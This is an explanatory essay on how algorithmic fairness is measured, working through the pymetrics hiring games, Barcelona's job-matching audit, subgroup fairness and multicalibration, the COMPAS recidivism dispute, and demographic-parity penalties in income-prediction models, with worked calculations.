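Bommasani and colleagues also report an overall impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which they describe only as a "microaverage across positions". It does not match the 0.90 from the pooled rates. They appear to have calculated the ratio within each position and averaged the results. The ratio for white applicants in the same column is 0.962. Dividing pooled rates would have given 1, because white applicants have the highest pooled rate, but an average of separate ratios falls below 1 whenever another group has the highest rate in some positions.

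The study's average probably gives larger positions more weight, as the word "microaverage" usually implies. An average that counts every position equally, calculated from the study's breakdown by occupation, is about 0.843 for Black applicants and 0.914 for Hispanic applicants. The study reports 0.839 and 0.916, and rounding cannot explain the differences.

The lower figure, 0.839, somewhat exaggerates the disparity between Black and white applicants. Some group comes top by luck in every small position, which pushes all the averages down. Dividing 0.839 by the white figure of 0.962 gives about 0.87, a rough estimate of how Black applicants fared against white applicants for the same job. Averaging gaps within jobs is still sensible because it avoids the distortions of pooling and can use positions too small to test separately.

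### Missing race data and the reach of US law

About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers did not guess the missing answers, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported a race. They expect the true amount of adverse impact to be higher than their count. The number of affected positions and people probably is higher, since over half of all positions were not tested for Black applicants. The percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from people who don't.

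It is also unclear how many of the 82 positions are subject to US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. Even for American jobs, failing the four-fifths test does not establish discrimination. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the test is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that because it is crude it will often flag the wrong practices for scrutiny. An employer would defend the games by showing that they predict performance, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether they do.

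### The vendor's own bias tests

Pymetrics had promised to prevent this problem. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote its documentation: "all pymetrics models are proactively de-biased before they are deployed". The company tests each new model on a "bias set" of past players whose race and sex it knows. If the lowest group's pass rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's, it retrains the model, and if no version passes, it deploys none. It also says it rechecks deployed models on actual applicants.

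Wilson and Mislove's team at Northeastern University examined pymetrics' source code in 2020 and concluded that the company did what it claimed. Training did not use demographic data, and the auditors failed to get a biased model past the checks with maliciously designed datasets. Pymetrics paid for the audit, but it paid in advance and had no say over publication. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the published account by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom worked for the company.

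Both results can be right, because a model can pass on the bias set and fail among the applicants to a particular job, who may be younger, live elsewhere or have different work experience. Pymetrics also used some of the 555 models in the data for several positions, so the same model can be used on quite different pools of applicants. Bana told Smith she guessed that the games disadvantage some groups because some behaviour in them acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having players inflate balloons, and a friend had pointed out to her that people close to poverty may be more cautious. She added that the study has no causal evidence.

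An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers found no disparity that would attract legal scrutiny, but it reported only pooled results. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the new study (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) defended such tools by arguing that the alternative is worse, because ordinary hiring is deeply flawed and AI is biased mainly because it learns from biased human behaviour. The new study cannot show whether that is true, because it does not compare the games with another way of screening the same applicants. Stanford HAI's statement that the tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes further than the evidence.

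### Rejected by all ten employers

The study also found a harm to individuals that no group average can show, pooled or not. Suppose 100 people, half of them Black, apply to the same two employers, and each employer rejects 50 people, half of them Black. Every impact ratio is 1 whether or not the employers use the same model, but about 25 people are rejected twice if the employers decide independently, compared with 50 if they share a model.

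Bommasani and colleagues use the term systemic rejection for cases where a person is turned down for every position they apply to. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, which is only about 21 people. If every application had the average 41.8% chance of rejection and the decisions were independent, the shares would be about 3% and 0.02%.

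That calculation is too simple, because some positions reject many more people than others. The researchers' baseline uses the selection rate $s_j$ of each position a person actually applied to, which makes the chance of being rejected by all of them

$$P(\text{no recommendation}) = \prod_j (1 - s_j).$$

They average this over applicants and find that the observed rate is significantly higher at every number of applications. This is partly because pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. In 42 cases, employers also shared the same model, so someone who applied to a second employer with that model would get the same score again.

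This is not enough to show that the shared vendor is at fault. Even when employers act independently, a candidate's results tend to be similar across them because some candidates are stronger than others, and the baseline ignores differences in ability. Bommasani and colleagues found that the baseline predicted rejections well in an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. But the economists had deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that would have made rejections cluster. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of the pymetrics applicants, which limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection.

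The researchers used a simulation to estimate how likely people were to be rejected everywhere they applied. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 of them. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. But people do not apply everywhere, and most in the data applied once. When the researchers drew only from models that shared applicants with the ones a person had really faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

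### Barcelona: balanced hiring, unequal shortlists

A single hiring process can also look fair at the end even if its earlier stages are unequal. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue and pick a shortlist from the results. The employer then makes the final choice.

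Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
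| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Some sectors had gaps in opposite directions. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so their selection rate was less than half that of men. In healthcare, women were 70.7% of those matched and 75.6% of those shortlisted, so men's selection rate was about 0.78 times that of women. Women were also matched to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, which a count of how many women found work would not show. This gap persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

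Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style audit would have cleared this system, but that depends on which stage the audit measured. In 2017 the gap in shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points and the overall rate was about 18%, which implies that women were shortlisted at roughly 0.7 times the rate of men. Even a simple audit of shortlists would have flagged the system that year. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points. The balanced hiring figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

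The audit could not identify what caused the gaps. The data include no qualifications or work experience, and neither the agency nor the auditors had access to TalentClue's matching rules. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. Some of the smaller findings are also unreliable. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at under a third of the men's rate, but there were only 285 such records. The figures on country of origin are inconsistent. The audit reports that 0.077% of non-EU candidates were forwarded to employers, but it puts the size of that group at 242, and one person would be 0.41% of it.

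The most striking gap in the data is the absence of people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this gap, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

### Fairness gerrymandering

The same thing can happen with combinations of personal characteristics. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system that accepts only Black men and white women:

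| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares only races or only sexes finds a 50% acceptance rate in every group, even though every Black woman and every white man is rejected. Pooling applications across jobs and stages can hide differences between races in the same way that pooling the sexes does here. If an auditor treats "applied for a finance job" as another characteristic, the pooled pymetrics figures are the totals in the right-hand column of a much larger table.

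Bommasani and colleagues also checked combinations of race and sex. Of the applications by Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 25.87% when they analysed Black applicants as a whole. Some of that increase comes from comparing more groups, which tends to raise the best rate and so makes the other groups look worse. For example, the average ratio was 0.908 for white women but 0.962 for white applicants as a whole. The researchers conclude that racial disparities are much the same among men and women.

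### Why nobody can check every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness as a remedy. The auditor chooses a large collection $G$ of groups, such as every combination of race, sex, age band and postcode, and requires that

$$P(x \in g)\,\big|P(\text{accept} \mid x \in g) - P(\text{accept})\big| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

The first factor is the group's share of the population, which reduces the weight of tiny groups whose rates are mostly noise. The second is the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate. The limit $\gamma$ is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. In the gerrymandered example, the product is 0 for men, women, Black people and white people, but ¼ × ½ = 0.125 for Black women.

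With two characteristics, an auditor can list every group. With ten yes/no characteristics, each of which a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, and with thirty there are about 200 trillion. A clever search might avoid checking them all, but Kearns and colleagues proved that no method can be fast in every case unless weak agnostic learning, the task of fitting a simple rule to noisy data, is also easy. The two problems are linked because the left-hand side of the inequality is the size of the covariance between belonging to $g$ and being accepted, so finding the worst-treated or best-treated group means finding the rule in $G$ that best tracks the system's decisions. Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for quite simple kinds of rule.

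In practice, auditors can use ordinary machine-learning methods to look for such a rule. If they find a badly treated group, anyone can confirm the gap by counting, but such a group may still exist even if they find none.

Weighting by size can also hide large gaps in small groups. The 82 positions with adverse impact each drew about 488 applications from Black applicants, or roughly 0.01% of all applications in the data. A 29-point gap in a group that small yields only about 0.00003 in the formula, far below any limit an auditor would realistically set. Subgroup fairness on the pooled data would therefore have missed the problem that Bommasani and colleagues found by testing each position separately.

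### Multicalibration

A related idea applies to predictions instead of decisions. A score is calibrated if it can be taken at face value, so that of all the people given a 70% chance of doing well in a job, 70% do. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, asked for this in every group of a large collection at once. If $f(x)$ is the predicted probability for person $x$, and $y$ is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it doesn't, then

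$$\big|E[\,y - v \mid f(x) = v,\ x \in g\,]\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every score } v,$$

with exceptions for groups and scores that have too few people to measure. Suppose everyone in the population of Black and white men and women gets a score of 0.5, while the true success rate is 70% for Black men and white women and 30% for the rest. The score is calibrated for each race and each sex, since all four averages are 50%. It is badly wrong for every combination of the two, and multicalibration would detect that.

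Their algorithm starts with any set of predictions, searches for a group and score where the average error exceeds $\alpha$, shifts those predictions to correct the error, and repeats until it finds no more. The search has the same computational difficulty as auditing for subgroup fairness, but it has worked on real data. Tax, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a version that needs no list of groups in advance, which Meta has used in hundreds of its production models. Such post-processing is not always necessary, since Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models with good overall calibration were often already fairly well calibrated within subgroups.

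Multicalibration would be hard to apply to a hiring tool like the one from pymetrics. It requires the true outcome for each person, and employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. It also allows large gaps in selection rates. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would do well in the job. A model that scores everyone at their group's rate is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but an employer using a threshold of 0.5 would accept everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

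## The COMPAS risk score: why average error rates mislead

Calibration was also central to the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness, which began in May 2016. The dispute was over a score that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

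ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, which mainly uses them to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They treated every medium or high score as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the raw counts, so anyone can redo the calculations:

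| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

### What each side measured

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from these counts because they divided them differently:

| Measure | Definition | Black | White |
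|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people with no new arrest who had a flag | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of people with a new arrest who had no flag | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of people with a flag who had a new arrest | 62.97% | 59.13% |
| Base rate | Share of the whole group with a new arrest | 51.43% | 39.36% |

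ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that started the dispute, relied on COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as a risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones not to have been flagged. COMPAS therefore did not satisfy equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

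Northpointe replied that the right comparison was the predictive value, which differs by only about four points. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equality on this measure predictive parity. Another group of critics, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS on the ground that it was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same risk in both groups:

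$$P(\text{reoffends} \mid \text{score} = s, \text{Black}) = P(\text{reoffends} \mid \text{score} = s, \text{white}) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

This is weaker than the version for probabilities, which does not apply here because COMPAS scores are only ranks from 1 to 10. Northpointe could also cite how well the score ranked people. In an earlier study by the company, a defendant who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not about 69% of the time among white defendants and 67% among Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower but even closer to each other, at 62.5% and 62.3%.

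The calibration is only approximate. Among people with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, and ProPublica found higher rates for Black defendants in every risk category. If anything, the score understated Black defendants' risk of arrest compared with white defendants'. Calibration was much worse between women and men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

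Some critics objected that ProPublica's threshold was too low. Counting only high scores as flags reduces the false positive rates to 16% and 5%, which narrows the gap in percentage points but increases the ratio. ProPublica's threshold comes close to maximising the gap between the two groups in the share of people flagged. That gap is 24.0 percentage points, and the most that any threshold could produce is 24.5 points, the total variation distance Chouldechova calculated between the two groups' scores.

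### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Chouldechova showed that the figures in the table are tied together by simple arithmetic. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. In total, $pN$ of them reoffend, and the software flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of those, which gives $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ correct flags. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

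$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

In Broward County, the false positive rate is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

Suppose Northpointe redesigned the score so that both groups had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 37%. The product of the last two factors would then be 0.42 for both groups. But the first factor depends only on the base rate, so the false positive rates would still differ, at 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. When base rates differ, a score can have equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

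Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores that have no threshold. Except in trivial cases, if a score is calibrated, the two groups' average scores must differ among reoffenders, among non-reoffenders, or both. In December 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported on these papers and described the disparity as an inevitable result of the test's design. It is more accurate to attribute the disparity to that design combined with unequal base rates.

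If the software kept predictive values equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to use a separate threshold for each group and let predictive values differ.

ProPublica's base rates are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only from defendants who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from those who did. But it inflates the predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the corrected base rate implies a predictive value of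 about 52%, not 61%.

### Infra-marginality

An error rate is an average over everyone in a group, including people who are nowhere near the threshold. It can therefore differ between groups even if the software knows each person's exact risk and applies the same rule to all of them. Suppose that groups A and B have 100 people each, and a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%:

| | Group A, 10% risk | Group A, 60% risk | Group B, 40% risk | Group B, 60% risk |
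|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Would reoffend | 5 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Would not reoffend | 45 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Decision | Release | Detain | Release | Detain |

In each group the court detains 50 people, 20 of whom would not have reoffended. Those 20 are among 65 non-reoffenders in group A and 50 in group B, so the false positive rates are 31% and 40%. The court releases 5 of the 35 reoffenders in group A and 20 of the 50 in group B, so the false negative rates are 14% and 40%. Both gaps come entirely from the people the court releases, whose risk is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Yet the court treats people with the same risk identically, as individual fairness requires if risk is the similarity metric.

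Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat people close to the threshold, but a group's average error rate also includes people further away. To reduce group B's false positive rate to 31%, the court would have to release about 23% of the people in group B with a 60% risk while still detaining everyone in group A with the same risk.

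The false positive rate can also fall without any benefit to the group. Suppose police start arresting people in group B for minor drug offences, which brings 50 more people before the court, each with a 10% risk of reoffending. The court releases them all, and 45 do not reoffend. Group B now has 95 non-reoffenders instead of 50, so its false positive rate falls from 40% to 21%, even though the court detains the same people as before and the group has suffered 50 extra arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example to argue that the rate is a poor guide to a group's welfare.

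They also tested the effect on the Broward County data, using their own model of the risk of a violent offence. In the data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for such an offence. With a single threshold of 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The model's predictions were about equally good for both groups, so weaker information about Black defendants could not explain the difference.

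The least harmful way to equalise the error rates was with thresholds of 31% and 17%. The paper assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but it appears to have swapped the figures, because it then describes the white threshold as too strict and the Black one as too lenient. If the white threshold is 17% and the Black one is 31%, a court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups, because most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the more lenient threshold.

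Making the predictions worse also equalised the false positive rates. As the researchers gradually blurred the differences between high-risk and low-risk Black defendants, fewer Black defendants scored above 25%. When the rates met, the score was barely better than chance at ranking Black defendants. The researchers described those it still flagged as "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

Predictive parity has the same weakness, which is a problem for Northpointe's defence. In one calculation on the COMPAS data, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that the best way to equalise predictive values was to detain non-white defendants with a risk above 5% but white defendants only above 27%. Non-white defendants had the higher base rate, so those above any shared threshold tended to reoffend more often than white defendants above it. Lowering their predictive value would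 have meant detaining many more low-risk people, in this case almost all non-white defendants.

An auditor can avoid these distortions by looking only at the margin. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) defines such a test, which compares the outcomes of people who score exactly at the threshold $t$:

$$E(Y \mid \text{group } 1, S = t) = E(Y \mid \text{group } 2, S = t).$$

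If people at the threshold reoffend less often in one group than in another, that group faces a stricter standard. But few people score exactly at the threshold, so the comparison needs a lot of data. It also relies on the scores themselves, so any calibrated score passes, even one designed to discriminate.

### Discriminating with a calibrated score

Calibration is also an average, taken over everyone with the same score. In the example above, suppose the developer leaves out the information that separates low-risk from high-risk members of group A, such as their previous convictions. Everyone in group A now gets a score of 35%, the group's average risk. The score is still calibrated, because 35% of them reoffend. But the court now releases all of group A, including the 50 people with a 60% risk, and still detains the 50 people in group B with the same risk.

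A calibrated score can still harm a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants, who live mostly in postcodes with high default rates. If Black and white people in the same postcode default equally often, the bank can base its score on postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. The score is calibrated, but it excludes nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have repaid. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. An inexperienced developer could accidentally do the same by leaving out useful variables.

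Multicalibration, which checks calibration within many subgroups, can expose the problem, but only if the subgroups reflect the missing information, such as previous convictions. The change in group A does lower its false positive rate to 0%, while group B's stays at 40%. An auditor who saw only those two rates could not tell whether the developer had hidden something or the groups had different risks, but would have good reason to ask which variables the developer left out.

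Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that developers should estimate risk as accurately as they can and then apply one threshold to everybody. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the advice about accuracy. The paper measures how far a system departs from applying a single threshold to people's true risk, and proves that, within a margin, more accurate systems depart less.

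### The case for equal error rates

Defenders of error-rate parity can accept this arithmetic and still object to the result. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the score may serve judges well but looks very different to defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals". A judge wants to know how many flagged people will reoffend, but a defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged, which was 45% for Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% for white defendants who did not.

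Chouldechova expressed the harm in terms of punishment. If a flag raises the penalty from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend is

$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}}).$$

If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, Black non-reoffenders serve an average of 2.6 months more than white non-reoffenders. Among reoffenders, the difference in false negative rates adds an average of 2.4 months for Black defendants. Infra-marginality may explain these gaps, but Black defendants still serve the extra time. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether fairness concerns the rule a court applies or the burden on people who do not reoffend.

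Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap could reflect bias in the score or differences in risk that those few variables do not capture.

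How much this matters also depends on what happens to people flagged as high-risk. If they get drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive may benefit the person flagged, and the people who lose out are those the software fails to flag.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests to measure reoffending, although many crimes never lead to an arrest. In 2015, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, the measured base rates will differ by more than the actual rates of reoffending do.

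This problem affects the two sides' figures differently. Imagine two groups of 100 people in which 50 reoffend. In each group the software flags 30 of the reoffenders and 15 of the others, so it performs identically. But police catch 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, whether or not the software flagged them:

| | True value, both groups | Measured, heavily policed group | Measured, lightly policed group |
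|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 53% | 33% |

Arrest data make the flags look more accurate for the more heavily policed group. If police catch Black offenders more often, the true predictive value could be lower for Black defendants than for white defendants, despite the similar values Northpointe cited. Heavier policing also lowers the measured false positive rate, so ProPublica could have understated the racial gap in that rate. The real distortion is harder to predict because COMPAS uses criminal history, which also depends on policing.

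Bias in arrests is therefore a strong objection to Northpointe's defence, but it doesn't justify error-rate parity as a design rule. In this example, a developer who equalised the measured false positive rates would create a gap in the true rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that equalized odds needs reliable data on what people actually did. Demographic parity can be applied without such data, which helps explain its popularity in law. But the paper also shows that when base rates differ, a system can satisfy both criteria only if its decisions are random.

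How serious the problem is probably depends on the offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that drug arrests in the United States are biased against Black and Hispanic people. For violent crime, they cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested was consistent with reports from victims and from offenders themselves. The main COMPAS score is more exposed to this problem because it also covers minor offences, such as driving with an expired licence. But the racial gap remains in the separate COMPAS score for violent crime, for which ProPublica found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

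### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Textbooks now treat part of the original argument as settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right", because the two sides were measuring different things that cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ. Researchers still disagree about what courts should do.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) is the strongest recent defence of fairness constraints. Using causal methods on the COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race causes higher scores rather than merely correlating with them, and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias already in the data. They also reject the common claim that fairer predictions must be less accurate and so endanger the public. That claim relies on measuring accuracy against arrests. If arrests are biased,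 a constraint that moves predictions further from arrests may move them closer to actual crime.

This is a good reason not to assume that every loss of measured accuracy harms public safety. It does not establish that equal error rates are the right correction, because that depends on the size and direction of the bias in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. This is hard to reconcile with the victim reports of violent offences that Corbett-Davies and Goel cite, though such reports are of little use for measuring drug crime, which has no victim to report it.

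Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that policymakers should compare the consequences of different policies instead of imposing any formal definition of fairness. They mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. That requirement never became law.

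As a compromise, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose keeping only the difference in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance, such as five percentage points, and otherwise minimising errors, weighted by how harmful each kind is. Under Chouldechova's formula, this is possible even with equal predictive values, but the false positive rates must then differ. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses COMPAS scores to illustrate a way of turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive values, Northpointe's preferred goal, which a single threshold generally fails to achieve.

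The most unusual proposal is to change the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), people decide whether to break a rule partly according to what they expect to happen if the system flags them. The designer first randomises some decisions so that both groups have the same error rates, then adjusts the penalties until both groups break the rule equally often. With equal base rates, the conflict between error rates and predictive values disappears. The drawback is that the same flag might bring a $500 fine for members of one group and an $800 fine for members of the other.

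## Income-prediction models: equal averages, unequal distributions

Developers can also train a model to predict well while keeping the gap between groups' average scores small. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, tested whether models trained this way score two groups alike. They concluded that researchers need better measures than ΔDP, the demographic parity gap.

The main tests used American census data. In Adult and KDD Census, two datasets from the 1990s, a model predicts whether a person's income is above $50,000. Two newer datasets, from the American Community Survey (ACS), cover income and employment. Researchers treat a high score from the model as a stand-in for a favourable decision, such as a loan, though the scores don't affect anyone in the datasets.

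### What the penalty achieved

Han and colleagues compared three neural networks. The plain one learned only to predict. The second had a penalty in its training objective, which grew with the gap in mean scores. The third was adversarial, which means that a rival network tried to guess each person's group from the score, and training rewarded scores that made this difficult. The results for sex, averaged over ten runs and multiplied by 100, were:

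| Data and network | Accuracy | Gap in mean scores | Gap in selection rates | Area between density curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, plain | 85.52% | 25.93 | 21.84 | 98.62 |
| Adult, penalised | 85.03% | 1.30 | 15.58 | 80.62 |
| Adult, adversarial | 76.34% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 87.92 |
| KDD Census, plain | 94.84% | 5.99 | 4.75 | 40.96 |
| KDD Census, penalised | 94.45% | 0.86 | 1.38 | 8.57 |
| KDD Census, adversarial | 93.66% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 5.11 |

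A density curve shows how common each score is within a group. On the table's scale, the area between two groups' curves ranges from 0, if their distributions are identical, to 200, if they have no scores in common.

On Adult, the penalty removed 95% of the gap in mean scores and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the area between the density curves fell by just 18%. For race, that area hardly changed, from 64.65 to 62.21. On ACS-Employment, the penalised network gave men and women almost the same mean score, but their density curves remained visibly different.

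The same penalty worked better on KDD Census, where it cut the area by 79% for sex and 46% for race. Even on Adult, one of the two averages revealed the problem. The gap in selection rates was still 15.58 points after training, so an auditor who checked it as well as the mean scores would have seen that something was wrong.

The adversarial network's small gaps on Adult are less impressive than they look, because the network is only about as accurate as a program that predicts a low income for everybody. About three quarters of the people in that dataset have low incomes. The network's area of 87.92 is also hard to interpret, since it varied by about 43 from run to run. If a network gives everyone nearly the same score, a tiny difference between the groups is enough to separate their density curves.

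Han and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy conflict more than researchers had thought. The table only partly supports this. One method that lost little accuracy left the distributions unequal, and another lost a lot of accuracy, but neither was designed to minimise the distances the paper proposes. Other methods equalise the distributions directly and could lose less accuracy.

### Why equal means are easy to produce

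Raising any woman's score by a given amount reduces a penalty on the mean gap equally, whether or not it brings her closer to being selected. Suppose the plain model scores ten men and ten women. Four men get 0.8 and six get 0.1, while one woman gets 0.8 and nine get 0.1. The mean is 0.38 for men and 0.17 for women.

Training could close the gap by raising three women's scores from 0.1 to 0.8, which would make the distributions identical, or by raising all nine low-scoring women's scores from 0.1 to 0.33. If the original scores were accurate probabilities, the second option would increase log loss, the usual measure of a network's prediction error, by only about 40% as much as the first. Training will therefore tend to produce something like the second option.

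Both means are then 0.38, but a threshold of 0.5 still selects 40% of the men and 10% of the women. The penalty has made the two distributions less alike, raising the total variation distance between them from 0.3 to 0.9 and the earth mover's distance from 0.21 to 0.28.

Developers keep using penalties on the gap in mean scores because they suit the way neural networks learn, which is by making small adjustments and following the resulting changes in the objective. The gap in mean scores changes smoothly, whereas the gap in selection rates stays constant until someone crosses the threshold and then jumps. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) uses a mean-score penalty for this reason, but warns that equal means do not imply equal selection rates and that reducing the penalty may not reduce the gap in decisions, so its experiments measure that gap separately.

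### The two proposed measures

Han and colleagues propose to replace the two versions of the gap with two areas. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the groups' density curves, and $F_0(x)$ and $F_1(x)$ are the shares of each group that score at most $x$, then for scores between 0 and 1

$$\text{ABPC} = \int_0^1 |f_0(x) - f_1(x)|\,dx, \qquad \text{ABCC} = \int_0^1 |F_0(x) - F_1(x)|\,dx.$$

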